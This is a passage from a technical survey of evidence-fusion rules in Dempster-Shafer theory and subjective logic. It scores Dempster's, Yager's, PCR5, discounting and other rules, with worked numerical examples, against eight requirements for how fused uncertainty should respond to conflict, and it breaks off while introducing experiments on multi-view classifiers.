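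1. A vacuous source changes nothing, because it has no evidence to contribute. If we fuse source 2, (0, 0.90, 0.10), with (0, 0, 1), u should stay at 0.10. This is one of the principles of Dubois and colleagues.

2. Independent agreement does not raise u, because a second source that reaches the same conclusion separately confirms the first. Fusing source 1, (0.80, 0, 0.20), with (0.90, 0, 0.10) should give a u of at most 0.10, the lower of the two inputs. The closest established principle is optimism, but the limit on u is new.

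3. With each source's own u fixed, more conflict never lowers the fused u. Otherwise, the more disputed of two cases could look safer. The check compares two pairs of sources that have the same uncertainties but different amounts of conflict. Destercke and Burger's axioms say how to measure the conflict, but the link to u is new.

4. Strong conflict between confident sources lifts u above both inputs. This is a new formulation, and the most debatable of the eight. A shared fault can justify it, and so can a system in which u is the only warning that anyone sees. For the check, "strong" means that each source has a u of at most 0.20 and puts all its belief on one label, and that the labels are opposite. The file meets these conditions, so its u should exceed 0.20.

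5. Order does not matter, because the order in which the opinions arrive says nothing about the file. With two sources, we can check this by swapping them, which is commutativity. Fusing three or more sources one after another also requires associativity, meaning that the grouping makes no difference.

6. A copied source adds nothing, because it has made no observation of its own. Fusing source 2 with itself should leave u at 0.10. This property, called idempotence, is well established in work on dependent sources, but it is not one of the eight fusion principles.

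7. A small change in stated confidence causes only a small change in the result, because sources rarely know their confidence to the third decimal place. More precisely, the change in the fused masses should be at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. One check fuses (0.99, 0, 0.01) with (0, 0.99, 0.01) and then raises the second source's disbelief to 0.999. This requirement is new.

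8. Further independent agreement can resolve a conflict, since new evidence should be able to settle a dispute. As a two-source check, we can treat the fused opinion on the file as one source and add a new source that supports x. A stronger check adds nine independent sources with source 1's opinion. The fused opinion should then favour x and have less uncertainty than the original conflict. This is also new.

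### How the standard rules score

In the table, "in pairs" means fusing the sources one after another, and "at once" means using the multi-source version of a rule. An arrow shows u before and after the change being tested, unless the cell is labeled otherwise.

| Requirement | Dempster's rule | Cumulative | Averaging | Weighted | Consensus and compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacuous source changes nothing | Yes | Yes | No: 0.10 → 0.182 | Yes | In pairs only; at once, 0.74 → 0.02 |
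| 2. Agreement does not raise u | Yes | Yes | No: 0.10 → 0.133 | No: 0.10 → 0.131 | Yes |
| 3. More conflict never lowers u | Only if measured by C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if measured by degree of conflict |
| 4. Strong conflict lifts u above 0.20 | No: 0.071 | No: 0.071 | No: 0.133 | No: 0.131 | Yes: 0.74 |
| 5. Order does not matter | Yes | Yes | At once only; in pairs, 0.185 or 0.141 | At once only; in pairs, 0.175 or 0.136 | At once only; in pairs, 0.347 or 0.852 |
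| 6. Copy adds nothing | No: 0.10 → 0.01 | No: 0.10 → 0.053 | With two sources only | With two sources only | No: 0.10 → 0.011 for a near-copy |
| 7. Small change, small effect | No: d 0.498 → 0.909 | No: d 0.498 → 0.909 | No: d 0.495 → 0.908 | No: d 0.495 → 0.909 | No: d 0 → 0.080 |
| 8. Agreement resolves conflict | Yes | Yes | Label only; 0.133 → 0.183 | Label only; 0.131 → 0.182 | In pairs only; at once, 0.74 → 1.00 |

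None of the rules meets all eight requirements. Cumulative, averaging and weighted fusion pass the third only because their u does not respond to conflict.

Dempster's rule and consensus-and-compromise fusion both respond to conflict, but they get opposite scores depending on how we measure it. In both pairs below, each source has uncertainty u = 0.10.

| Pair | C | Degree of conflict | u, Dempster's rule | u, consensus and compromise |
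|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) | 0.405 | 0.008 | 0.0168 | 0.015 |
| (0.90, 0, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.0137 | 0.244 |

The two sources in the first pair are undecided and nearly identical, while those in the second pair both lean towards x, but to different extents. The first pair conflicts more as measured by C, and Dempster's rule gives it the higher u. The second pair conflicts more as measured by the degree of conflict, and consensus and compromise fusion gives it the higher u. Ranking the second pair higher is more useful for detecting disagreement, even though C fits Destercke and Burger's axioms better.

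The order check adds a third source, (0.70, 0, 0.30), which is right about the file. In each cell, the first value of u comes from fusing the wrong source second, and the other from fusing it last. With consensus and compromise fusion, u is 0.347 when the wrong source is fused second, because the last source then helps to settle the conflict. When the two correct sources are fused first, they form a very confident opinion, so the wrong source creates a larger conflict and u is 0.852. Van der Heijden and colleagues defined their multi-source versions to remove this dependence on order. But with consensus and compromise fusion, fusing everything at once also means that a vacuous source can hide a conflict and that further agreement can't resolve one. A user who wants to avoid both problems has to fuse in pairs and accept that the order matters.

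Averaging and weighted fusion pass the copy check only with two sources, because a copy counts as an extra vote when other sources are present.

The multi-source formula for consensus and compromise fusion divides by zero when the opinions are identical and no belief is left over for the compromise. When opinions are nearly identical, small changes to them can also change the result sharply. Fusing (0.800, 0, 0.200) with (0.801, 0, 0.199) gives (0.960, 0, 0.040). Changing the second opinion to (0.799, 0.001, 0.200) gives (0.879, 0.080, 0.040), so 0.001 of disbelief becomes 0.080. The other four rules handle these opinions smoothly but are unstable when two nearly certain sources contradict each other, because their results depend on the ratio of the sources' uncertainties.

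### Agreement or duplication?

Returning the original opinion when two identical ones are fused leaves u unchanged, so it is compatible with both the second and sixth requirements. The conflict arises because independent agreement should lower u. Suppose two classifiers both report (0.80, 0, 0.20), each based on 8 units of evidence. If the evidence is separate, there are 16 units and u should be 0.111. If one classifier is a copy of the other, there are still 8 units and u should stay at 0.20. If half of each classifier's evidence is shared, there are 12 units and u should be 0.143. The opinions are the same in all three cases, so no rule that uses only the opinions can give the right u in every case.

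Cattaneo's *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* makes a similar point about a generalised version of Dempster's rule. When the sources may be dependent, the rule gives a set of possible combinations, and the user has to choose one. With ten identical reports of 8 units of evidence each, the combined u can be anywhere from 0.024 if all the evidence is separate to 0.20 if it is all shared.

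The cautious rule, which keeps only the strongest support for each label, always treats identical reports as copies. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, point out that it has no neutral element, so even a vacuous opinion can change the result. Dempster's rule without rescaling leaves an opinion unchanged when it is fused with a vacuous one. They prove that, of all the rules that have this property and work on the same weights, Dempster's rule without rescaling commits to the least belief.

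For a yes-or-no question, the normalised cautious rule avoids this problem because no weight that matters exceeds 1, the weight a vacuous source gives. With more labels, some weights can exceed 1. Suppose a source gives 0.40 to "A or B", 0.40 to "A or C" and 0.20 to "don't know". Its weight for A is 1.8, which offsets the support that A would otherwise get from the overlap between the two sets. Fusing this opinion with a vacuous one replaces the 1.8 with 1, which removes the offset. The result is 0.44 for A, 0.22 for each of the two sets and 0.11 for "don't know". Fusion with a source that has no evidence has created belief in A and nearly halved the uncertainty.

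### A confident source in the minority

The fourth and eighth requirements also conflict when one confident source contradicts several others. If any single confident dissenter is enough to keep u high, further agreement among the others can never lower it. This happens in consensus and compromise fusion when it fuses all the sources at once. When one source classifies the file as x and another contradicts it, u is 0.74. A second independent source for x raises u to 0.895, a third raises it to 0.965, and with ten it is practically 1. The dissenter assigns no belief to x, so there is no consensus, and normalisation gives nearly all the mass to the conflict.

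At the other extreme, a rule may let the majority win only when it is very large. Suppose the dissenter reports (0, 0.999, 0.001) and every other source reports (0.80, 0, 0.20). Dempster's rule needs five supporters of x before x becomes the favoured label. Cumulative fusion needs 250, because the dissenter has 1,998 units of evidence and each supporter has 8. Both rules meet the eighth requirement, but 250 extra sensors are rarely available.

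P(x) rises much faster with added supporters under the broken-source model. If each source has an independent 10% chance of being broken, two supporters raise P(x) to 0.67 and three raise it to 0.92. As before, the dissenter's extreme confidence has little effect once faults are possible. For the original file, a second supporter raises P(x) from 0.39 to 0.80 and a third raises it to 0.96.

A simpler approach is to side with the majority. *A Redundancy Metric Set within Possibility Theory for Multi-Sensor Systems* describes majority-guided fusion, which finds the largest consistent group of sources, fuses that group and discards the rest. This breaks the fairness principle, because the minority has no effect on the result. It can also discard the only informative source. For example, ten virus scanners that share an outdated signature list may all classify a new file as harmless, while one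 program that ran the file reports an attack. Whether to side with the majority therefore depends on whether its members could have made the same mistake.

### Which requirements to give up

*A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion* (Pichon, Destercke and Burger) recommends stating assumptions about the sources explicitly and choosing them by weighing the specificity of the result against its consistency. For the file, assuming that both sources are reliable gives a specific but contradictory result, while assuming only that at least one is reliable gives the consistent but empty (0, 0, 1). The requirements involve the same kind of choice.

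A fusion rule for independent sensors does not need to meet the requirement that copies add nothing. Denœux's *Information Fusion using Belief Functions* gives non-overlapping samples as an example of distinct evidence, and two such samples with identical counts contain twice as much information as one. The rule should let agreement lower u and resolve conflicts. It should raise u above the inputs' values only when neither side has a clear majority and the sensors could share a fault, such as the failure of a common power supply. If their faults are independent, the conflict should raise the entropy of the label instead.

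For near-copies of one model, such as a network trained several times on the same data, the requirement that further agreement resolves conflict is the one to drop. The copies may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Stability matters more here because the copies will often produce nearly identical opinions, and consensus and compromise fusion is unstable for such opinions. When near-copies contradict each other, a higher u is reasonable, since at least one of them is confident for a reason that does not come from the shared data. If other sources are present, an analyst should average the near-copies into one opinion before fusing it with the others, as with exact copies.

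A system that can refer cases to a person should keep the requirements that make conflict visible, and it can leave some conflicts unresolved. Vacuous sources should also have no effect, because otherwise a switched-off sensor could suppress the warning. Sometimes the conflict is itself the finding, as in Pichon and colleagues' example of maritime security, where inconsistent information may reveal a ship that is faking its identification signal. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* notes that C does not fully express conflict, so a warning should also account for the distance between the sources' opinions.

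Referring every case with a confident dissenter makes more work for reviewers. Suppose ten independent classifiers are each confidently wrong in 5% of cases and otherwise right. At least one will dissent from the correct label in 40% of cases, and all of these would go to a reviewer. Requiring at least two dissenters reduces this to 8.6%, but the system would then ignore a single classifier that was right when the other nine were wrong. If the classifiers' errors are correlated, this will happen more often than these figures imply.

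## Which repairs make uncertainty rise with conflict?

One family of proposed repairs changes the fusion rule so that it assigns the conflict mass C differently, and the other gives unreliable sources less weight before fusing them. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. Some repairs in each family raise the uncertainty mass u when sources contradict each other, but these fail other requirements, and several well-known repairs do not raise u.

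### Where the conflict mass can go

Every rule in the first family starts from the same four products. For the malicious file these are 0.08 for x, 0.18 for not-x, 0.02 for "don't know" and 0.72 for the conflict. The rule then gives each outcome a share w of the conflict:

final mass = product mass + w·C, where the shares sum to 1.

Smarandache and Dezert's *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence* traces this formula to Inagaki and to Lefèvre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe, who arrived at it independently ten years later. Any set of shares defines a rule, so there are infinitely many rules. Dempster's rule divides the 0.72 in proportion to the three surviving products, which gives 0.463 to not-x and only 0.051 to "don't know".

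| Rule | Where the 0.72 goes | b | d | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | All three outcomes, in proportion to their products | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.071 |
| Smets | The empty set | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| Yager; Dubois and Prade | "Don't know" | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.740 |
| SDL | All three outcomes, in proportion to the sources' average masses | 0.368 | 0.504 | 0.128 |
| Proportional redistribution (PCR5) | x and not-x | 0.419 | 0.561 | 0.020 |
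| EvidentialRAG, default setting | 60% to "don't know", the rest to x and not-x | 0.169 | 0.379 | 0.452 |

Philippe Smets's rule leaves the 0.72 on the empty set, which contains no label. Smets allowed for an "open world", where mass on the empty set may mean that the true answer is missing from the list. A file is either malicious or not, so here the 0.72 can only serve as a warning, separate from u, which is just 0.02. Trabelsi, Elouedi and Lefèvre, in *Belief function combination*, give the usual way to turn such masses into a probability, which is to split the "don't know" mass u evenly between the labels and divide by the mass outside the empty set. For x that gives (0.08 + 0.01)/0.28 = 0.321, the same as under Dempster's rule, so the decision doesn't change.

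The mass on the empty set is also a less reliable sign of conflict when there are many sources, because, as Trabelsi and colleagues point out, it tends towards 1 as their number grows. Ten identical, undecided sources with the opinion (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) put 0.995 on the empty set, although they do not disagree. To prevent this, the CWAC rule takes a weighted average of Smets's and Dempster's results, with the weight on Smets's result equal to the largest distance between any two sources' masses. That distance is zero for identical sources, so CWAC puts no mass on the empty set. For the file, the distance is 0.85, which keeps 0.61 on the empty set. But u is still only 0.028, so a system has to check the mass on the empty set to detect the conflict.

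### Yager's rule and the rule of Dubois and Prade

Ronald Yager's rule moves the whole conflict mass to u:

u = u1·u2 + C.

The file's opinion becomes (0.08, 0.18, 0.74), the same as under consensus and compromise fusion. Smarandache and Dezert call C in this rule an "absolute discounting term", because Yager assumes that conflicting sources give an unreliable result. The formula has no division, so small changes in confidence have small effects. For the near-dogmatic pair (0.99, 0, 0.01) and (0, 0.999, 0.001), Yager's rule gives (0.001, 0.010, 0.989), with a projected probability of 0.50 instead of the 0.09 from Dempster's rule.

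C measures disagreement imperfectly because it also includes the split of belief within each opinion, so this rule can raise uncertainty even when the opinions agree. For example, fusing two identical opinions of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) raises u from 0.10 to 0.415.

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that both sources are reliable when they are compatible and that one is right when they conflict, so their rule moves conflicting mass to the union of the two answers. With two labels, that union is "don't know", and the rule gives the same result as Yager's. With three labels, it keeps more information. For Zadeh's two doctors, Yager's rule gives 0.0001 to the tumour and 0.9999 to "don't know". Dubois and Prade's rule gives 0.98 to "concussion or meningitis", about 0.01 to each of the other two pairs of diagnoses, and 0.0001 to the tumour.

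The rule of Dubois and Prade can lose mass if the list of possible answers changes. *An introduction to DSmT* (Dezert and Smarandache, 2009) gives an example in which two witnesses report on three suspects, and an alibi later rules out the third. The first witness gives the suspects 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, with 0.3 on "suspect 1 or 2". The second gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, with 0.1 on "suspect 1 or 2". With suspect 3 ruled out, the conflict mass is 0.65. Dempster's rule leaves 0.086 on "suspect 1 or 2", and Yager's leaves 0.68. The rule of Dubois and Prade gives 0.34 to suspect 1, 0.25 to suspect 2 and 0.35 to "suspect 1 or 2", which sum to only 0.94. The missing 0.06 is 0.2 × 0.3, the product of the masses the witnesses gave suspect 3. The rule assigns this product to the union of their two answers, but that union contains only suspect 3, so the mass is lost. Dezert and Smarandache's own hybrid rule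 moves such products to full ignorance, which here is "suspect 1 or 2", and so raises its mass to 0.41.

### Yager's rule depends on the order

Suppose we add a third source with the same opinion as source 1, so two opinions are (0.80, 0, 0.20) and one is (0, 0.90, 0.10). Under Yager's rule, the fused opinion depends on which two we fuse first.

| Fused first | After two sources | After three sources | P |
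|---|---|---|---|
| The two that agree | (0.96, 0, 0.04) | (0.096, 0.036, 0.868) | 0.53 |
| Two that conflict | (0.08, 0.18, 0.74) | (0.672, 0.036, 0.292) | 0.82 |

In the first row, the combined opinion of the agreeing sources is already very confident when the dissenting source is added, so nearly all of the dissenting source's belief produces conflict. In the second row, the early conflict has already been converted to "don't know", which the last source can replace with belief in x. The same reports therefore give high uncertainty in one order and a fairly confident answer in the other.

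Smarandache and Dezert explain in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* that the remedy is to store the products before moving the conflict. Each new source is combined with the stored products, and the conflict moves to u only when a result is needed. This gives u = 0.868 in every order, but it ignores the majority. With ten sources for x and one against, u is 0.90 and belief in x is only 0.10. Yager's rule can either let later agreement settle an early dispute, by fusing in pairs, or remove the dependence on order, by storing the products, but it cannot do both.

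### Returning the conflict to the labels that caused it

Smarandache and Dezert prefer to give the conflict back to the labels involved in it. Their fifth and most exact version, PCR5, divides each conflicting product in proportion to the two masses that produced it. The product b1·d2 gives

b1·d2·b1/(b1+d2) to x and b1·d2·d2/(b1+d2) to not-x,

and the product d1·b2 is divided in the same way. For the file, the 0.72 came from 0.80 and 0.90, so 0.339 goes to x and 0.381 to not-x. The fused opinion is (0.419, 0.561, 0.020).

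The rule's u is always u1·u2, so for the file it is even lower than under Dempster's rule. Smarandache and Dezert intend this. They argue that "don't know" takes no part in a conflict between x and not-x, so it should receive none of the conflicting mass, and they criticise Dempster's rule for giving it some. They treat u purely as a lack of evidence, so a system that monitors only u gets no warning of the conflict.

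PCR5 does repair the split between the labels. The near-dogmatic pair gives (0.493, 0.507, 0.00001), close to an even split, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 no longer decides the answer. Dissonance, which measures how evenly the belief is split, is 0.99 for this opinion, so anyone who checks dissonance or label entropy can easily see the conflict.

Adding a vacuous source doesn't change the result of PCR5, and Smarandache and Dezert list this among the main properties of a good rule. The SDL rule lacks this property because it divides the conflict according to the sources' average masses, and a vacuous source raises the average for "don't know". For the file, adding one raises u from 0.128 to 0.332.

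With more than two sources, PCR5 can favour the wrong label more strongly as more sources support the right one. Its general formula weights each side by the product of the masses on that side, and a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every extra factor. Two sources for x and one against give (0.471, 0.525, 0.004), which still favours the wrong label. Ten sources for x and one against give (0.245, 0.755, 0.000), a larger error. Fusing the sources in pairs avoids this. Adding a second source for x to the fused result gives (0.699, 0.297, 0.004), but the outcome then depends again on the order of fusion.

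### Moving part of the conflict to uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use a compromise between these rules for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from documents that a search has found. A smaller language model reads each passage and assigns amounts of evidence to the candidate answers. The usual formulas turn these amounts into opinions, and the system fuses them with

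u = u1·u2 + λ·C.

A share λ of the conflicting mass, between 0 and 1, goes to "don't know", and the rest goes to the candidate answers in proportion to their non-conflicting products. Setting λ = 1 gives Yager's rule. Dempster's rule gives "don't know" a small part of the conflict, so λ = 0 does not reproduce it. Matching Dempster's result for the file requires λ = 0.071.

Hossain and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 on validation data, which gives the file u = 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.452. Their system answers directly if u is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if u is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer above that. If the two opinions on the file came from two passages, the system would explain that the passages disagree. With λ = 1 it would decline to answer, and with λ = 0 it would state that the file is harmless.

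The system fuses passages one after another, so its result depends on their order, as with Yager's rule. With two passages for x and one against, u is 0.522 if the agreeing passages are fused first and 0.273 if a conflicting pair is. The order alone would determine here whether the system reports a disagreement or gives a direct answer. Hossain and colleagues also compute the average conflict mass over all pairs of passages, which does not depend on the order. They use it only as a diagnostic, to avoid counting the conflict twice.

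The partial transfer does not fix how belief is split between the labels either. The non-conflicting products for the near-dogmatic pair are still in a ratio of about 1 to 10, so at λ = 0.6 the fused opinion is (0.037, 0.370, 0.593). The label favored by the source that reports 0.999 still gets ten times as much belief as the label favored by the source that reports 0.99, although the high u now indicates that neither should be trusted.

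### Discounting every source by a fixed amount

The second family goes back to Shafer's 1976 book. If η is the reliability of a source, Shafer's discounting replaces its opinion with

b' = η·b, d' = η·d, u' = 1 − η + η·u.

At η = 1 the opinion stays the same, and at η = 0 it becomes vacuous.

Discounting is equivalent to assuming a fixed fault rate. If a source works with probability η and provides no information when broken, it validly supports x with probability η·b and provides no information with probability 1 − η + η·u. Discounting both sources and then applying Dempster's rule therefore gives the same results as the broken-source model with independent faults.

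With η = 0.9, the near-dogmatic pair becomes (0.891, 0, 0.109) and (0, 0.899, 0.101). Dempster's rule then combines them into (0.452, 0.493, 0.055), so the false certainty is gone. But u is still lower than in either discounted opinion, because Dempster's rule never returns a u above the smaller of the two input values. For the file, the same discount gives a u of 0.128.

A stronger discount can raise u further, but it applies whether or not the sources agree. η would have to fall to about 0.78 to raise the file's u to source 1's original 0.20. With that η, two sources that agree, (0.80, 0, 0.20) and (0.90, 0, 0.10), fuse to a u of 0.112 instead of 0.020. A fixed discount also doesn't stop u from shrinking toward zero as more sources are added. At η = 0.9, ten sources split five against five still give 0.874 to the wrong label, with a u of 0.0002.

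Discounting is most useful when we know that one source is worse than another. If we trust source 1 fully and source 2 with η = 0.5, the file's opinion becomes (0.688, 0.141, 0.172), which favours the right label. Any η below 0.89 for source 2 gives the same label, so a rough estimate of reliability can correct the label even when it barely changes u.

Trabelsi and colleagues set η to the classifier's measured accuracy. Each classifier names one label and gives it a mass of 1 before discounting. One of their classifiers has an accuracy of 75.65% on a diabetes dataset, so its vote for x becomes (0.757, 0, 0.243). With a base rate of 0.5, this projects to 0.88, well above the classifier's accuracy. A coin toss carries no information, but it has an accuracy of 0.5 on balanced labels and would project to 0.75. These projections are too high because a broken source is still right half the time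 by luck. If errors are equally common for both labels, η should be 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy. That gives 0.513 for the diabetes classifier, whose vote then projects to 0.757, and zero for the coin toss.

### Discounting by the measured conflict

Bezirganyan and colleagues set the discount for each case according to how much the sources conflict. Their method, discounted belief fusion, has five steps.

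1. Calculate the degree of conflict between every pair of sources and store the values in a matrix. For the file, the value is 0.612.
2. Subtract each value from 1 to get an agreement factor, here 0.388. Each source's agreement with itself is 1.
3. Multiply all the agreement factors of a source to get its reliability η. With two sources, both get η = 0.388.
4. Discount each opinion with Shafer's formula. Source 1 becomes (0.310, 0, 0.690) and source 2 becomes (0, 0.349, 0.651).
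5. Average the evidence of all the discounted opinions at once.

The fused opinion is (0.151, 0.180, 0.670), with a projected probability of 0.49. Averaging without the discount would have given an uncertainty of only 0.133. Both sources lose the same fraction of belief because, as Bezirganyan and colleagues argue, it is impossible to tell from two conflicting opinions alone which source is reliable. With more sources, one that contradicts many others gets a larger discount than one that contradicts few.

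They compare the method with the standard rules on Zadeh's example, where the two doctors have no uncertainty at all.

| Fusion method | Concussion | Meningitis | Tumour | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.4950 | 0.4950 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Averaging fusion | 0.4950 | 0.4950 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Discounted belief fusion, λ = 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0001 | 0.9900 |
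| Discounted belief fusion, λ = 3 | 0.1533 | 0.1533 | 0.0031 | 0.6903 |

The λ in this table is an exponent, unrelated to the share λ in EvidentialRAG. Bezirganyan and colleagues added it because multiplying many agreement factors can make η very small even when the sources hardly disagree. If D is the degree of conflict between two sources, the agreement factor becomes

A = (1 − D^λ)^(1/λ).

At λ = 1 this equals the original 1 − D. A larger λ stops the method from responding to mild conflicts, but it also weakens the response to serious ones. The last column of the next table shows results for ten sources that all support x, five with the opinion (0.80, 0, 0.20) and five with (0.90, 0, 0.10).

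| λ | Agreement factor for the file | u for the file | u for ten sources that support x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.670 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.791 | 0.323 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.211 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.963 | 0.169 | 0.133 |

At λ = 1, the ten agreeing sources have more uncertainty after fusion than any of them had alone, only because half are slightly more confident than the rest. With a hundred such sources, u would reach 0.86. Setting λ = 4 fixes this, but the file's u drops below source 1's 0.20. A λ of 2 or 3 works for both examples, though other data may need a different value. Bezirganyan and colleagues suggest choosing λ on a validation set or by how strict the application must be about conflict.

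The averaging step has a drawback that no value of λ removes. A vacuous source doesn't conflict with other sources, so it causes no discount, but it still counts in the average. Adding one to the file raises u from 0.670 to 0.753, and adding one to source 2 alone raises u from 0.10 to 0.182. A vacuous source can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot hide a real conflict, as it can under consensus and compromise fusion.

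A single dissenter can also keep uncertainty high. With ten sources for x and one against, each of the ten conflicts with the dissenter, which cuts each supporter's reliability η to 0.388 at λ = 1. The fused opinion favours x, but u is 0.710, higher than for the original pair, and it never falls below 0.69 however many supporters we add. Duplicating a source, by contrast, weakens a lone opponent. If we add a copy of source 2, source 1 conflicts with two sources and its η falls to 0.15. Fused belief in x, the right label, then drops from 0.151 to 0.033.

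### Averaging the conflict over pairs

An older method avoids the problem with the single dissenter. *Fusion of Opinions under Uncertainty and Conflict* (Habib, Ries and colleagues, 2012) proposes it for rating cloud providers from sources such as customer feedback, expert assessments and the providers' own statements. The method averages the evidence, then multiplies the certainty of the result, 1 − u, by 1 minus the degree of conflict. The degree of conflict is based on how each source divides its belief between the labels, not on projected probabilities, so it is 0.72 for the file. Averaging gives a certainty of 0.867, and multiplying by 0.28 lowers it to 0.243. The fused opinion is (0.075, 0.168, 0.757).

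For more than two sources, Habib and colleagues considered multiplying the pairwise values but rejected this because certainty would shrink as sources were added and one radical outlier would have too much influence. Discounted belief fusion, published 13 years later, multiplies each source's agreement factors and has both problems. Habib and colleagues instead average the degree of conflict over all pairs. With ten sources for x and one against, only 10 of the 55 pairs conflict, so the average is 0.13. The fused u is 0.290, and x is clearly the favoured label.

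But averaging over pairs lets vacuous sources hide a conflict. Adding one vacuous source to the file creates two new pairs with no conflict, which lowers the average conflict from 0.72 to 0.24 and u from 0.757 to 0.383. An analyst would have to remove vacuous sources first, and weakly informed ones would still lower u.

Habib and colleagues also report the degree of conflict next to the fused opinion, so a user can tell whether a high u comes from conflict or from a lack of evidence.

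### The repairs against the eight requirements

The table scores five repairs on the requirements for a well-behaved fused uncertainty. EvidentialRAG uses a share of 0.6, and discounted belief fusion uses an exponent of 1. The fixed-discount repair applies a discount of 0.9 and then Dempster's rule. The order check uses two sources with source 1's opinion and one with source 2's. The last check adds nine more supporters of x to the file.

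| Requirement | Yager | PCR5 | EvidentialRAG | Fixed discount | Discounted belief fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacuous source changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the discount | No: 0.10 → 0.182 |
| 2. Agreement does not raise u | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: 0.10 → 0.168 |
| 3. More conflict never lowers u | Only if measured by C | Yes, but u never responds | Only if measured by C | Only if measured by C | Only if measured by degree of conflict |
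| 4. Strong conflict lifts u above 0.20 | Yes: 0.740 | No: 0.020 | Yes: 0.452 | No: 0.128 | Yes: 0.670 |
| 5. Order does not matter | At once only; in pairs, 0.868 or 0.292 | At once only; in pairs, b is 0.542 or 0.699 | No: 0.522 or 0.273 | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Copy adds nothing | No: 0.10 → 0.01 | No: 0.10 → 0.01 | No: 0.10 → 0.01 | No: 0.19 → 0.036 | With two sources only |
| 7. Small change, small effect | Yes | Yes | No: d 0.206 → 0.370 | Yes: d 0.471 → 0.493 | Yes |
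| 8. Agreement resolves conflict | Only if the dissenter comes early | In pairs only; at once, d = 0.755 | Only if the dissenter comes early | Yes | Label only; 0.670 → 0.710 |

The three repairs that raise u above 0.20 all have trouble with the last requirement, because one confident source that disagrees with the rest can keep u high. The fixed discount lets the majority outweigh that source, but u doesn't indicate the conflict when two sources contradict each other.

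The fixed discount is the better choice for independent sensors with known fault rates, because they don't need a high u under conflict or protection against copies. Yager's rule and discounted belief fusion suit cases where the sources could share a fault or where u is the only number anyone checks. Of these two, Yager's rule handles vacuous sources better and discounted belief fusion handles copies better, at least when there are only two sources.

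### Learned discount factors

Some designers let training set the discounts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion*, classify cases with missing views, which they fill in from typical examples. Because a filled-in view can be confidently wrong, their network learns one factor γ per view and fuses the evidence as

e = γ1·e1 + γ2·e2.

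If training had set γ to 1 for source 1 and 0.2 for source 2, the file would have 8 units of evidence for x and 3.6 against. The resulting opinion, (0.588, 0.265, 0.147), favours the right label.

However, u would also be 0.147 if source 2 had supported x, because it depends only on the total evidence. Huang and colleagues argue that conflicting evidence should increase uncertainty, but their factors are fixed after training and do not change when sources conflict in a particular case. Their definition is also inconsistent because it multiplies the beliefs by γ but leaves the formula for u as the plain harmonic mean. With these factors, the three masses for the file are 0.267, 0.120 and 0.133, which sum to 0.52 instead of 1. The formula for the evidence avoids this error, but the two are not equivalent, as Huang and colleagues state.

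Li and colleagues learn each source's reliability separately for different kinds of cases, since a source that misleads in one setting may be dependable in another. They group similar past cases and examine those where fusion gave the wrong label. Within each group, they lower the weight of sources that supported the wrong label and raise the weight of those that supported the correct one. A new case gets the weights of the group it belongs to. Their fusion rule draws on both families by mixing a weighted consensus with a cautious term based on Dubois and Prade's rule. The cautious term counts for more when the overall conflict is high.

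Learned weights can only reflect faults that occurred in the training data. Bezirganyan and colleagues raise this objection to another method, which uses a fixed factor for each view and class, and they therefore compute reliability afresh for every case. If a camera was reliable throughout training and its lens cracks after deployment, a learned factor will still give it the same weight, whereas a discount based on conflict will take effect as soon as the camera's output conflicts with another source's.

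## What have experiments with trained classifiers shown?

The opinions on the malicious file were fixed numbers, but in a working system evidential classifiers produce them, so an experiment tests the fusion rule and the networks together. Researchers usually train one network per view, give the system cases whose views contradict each other, and check whether the fused uncertainty mass u is higher than for ordinary cases.

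### How a network learns to output evidence

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, set the pattern that most later methods follow. They train a network for each view to output an amount of evidence for each label, and fuse the resulting opinions with Dempster's rule. With α_k = e_k + 1 for each label k and S the sum of the α_k, the loss for a training case with true label y is

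ψ(S) − ψ(α_y),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the distribution that the opinion corresponds to.

If there are two labels and the network puts all its evidence e on one of them, the loss is 1/(e+1) when that label is right and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(e+1) when it is wrong. Source 2's 18 units of evidence would therefore give a loss of 0.05 on a harmless file and 3.55 on a malicious one.

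This loss does not force the evidence for wrong labels down to zero, so Han and colleagues add a penalty on that evidence. They increase its weight gradually during training, because a strong penalty at the start can teach the network to output almost no evidence for any label. They apply the loss to each view's opinion and to the fused opinion. Xu and colleagues, who proposed averaging fusion for conflicting views, add a third term that penalises the degree of conflict between views. They train only on clean cases, so the networks learn to agree and are not given contradictory cases until the test.

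### The swapped-view test

Researchers create a conflict by replacing one view of a test case with the same kind of view from a case of another class, while keeping the original case's true label. They then compare u for swapped and clean cases, often using the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen swapped case has a higher u than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means u separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, swapped cases tend to have a lower u than clean ones.

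Five datasets appear in most of these studies.

| Dataset | Labels | Views |
|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 10 digits | Six sets of features of the written digit |
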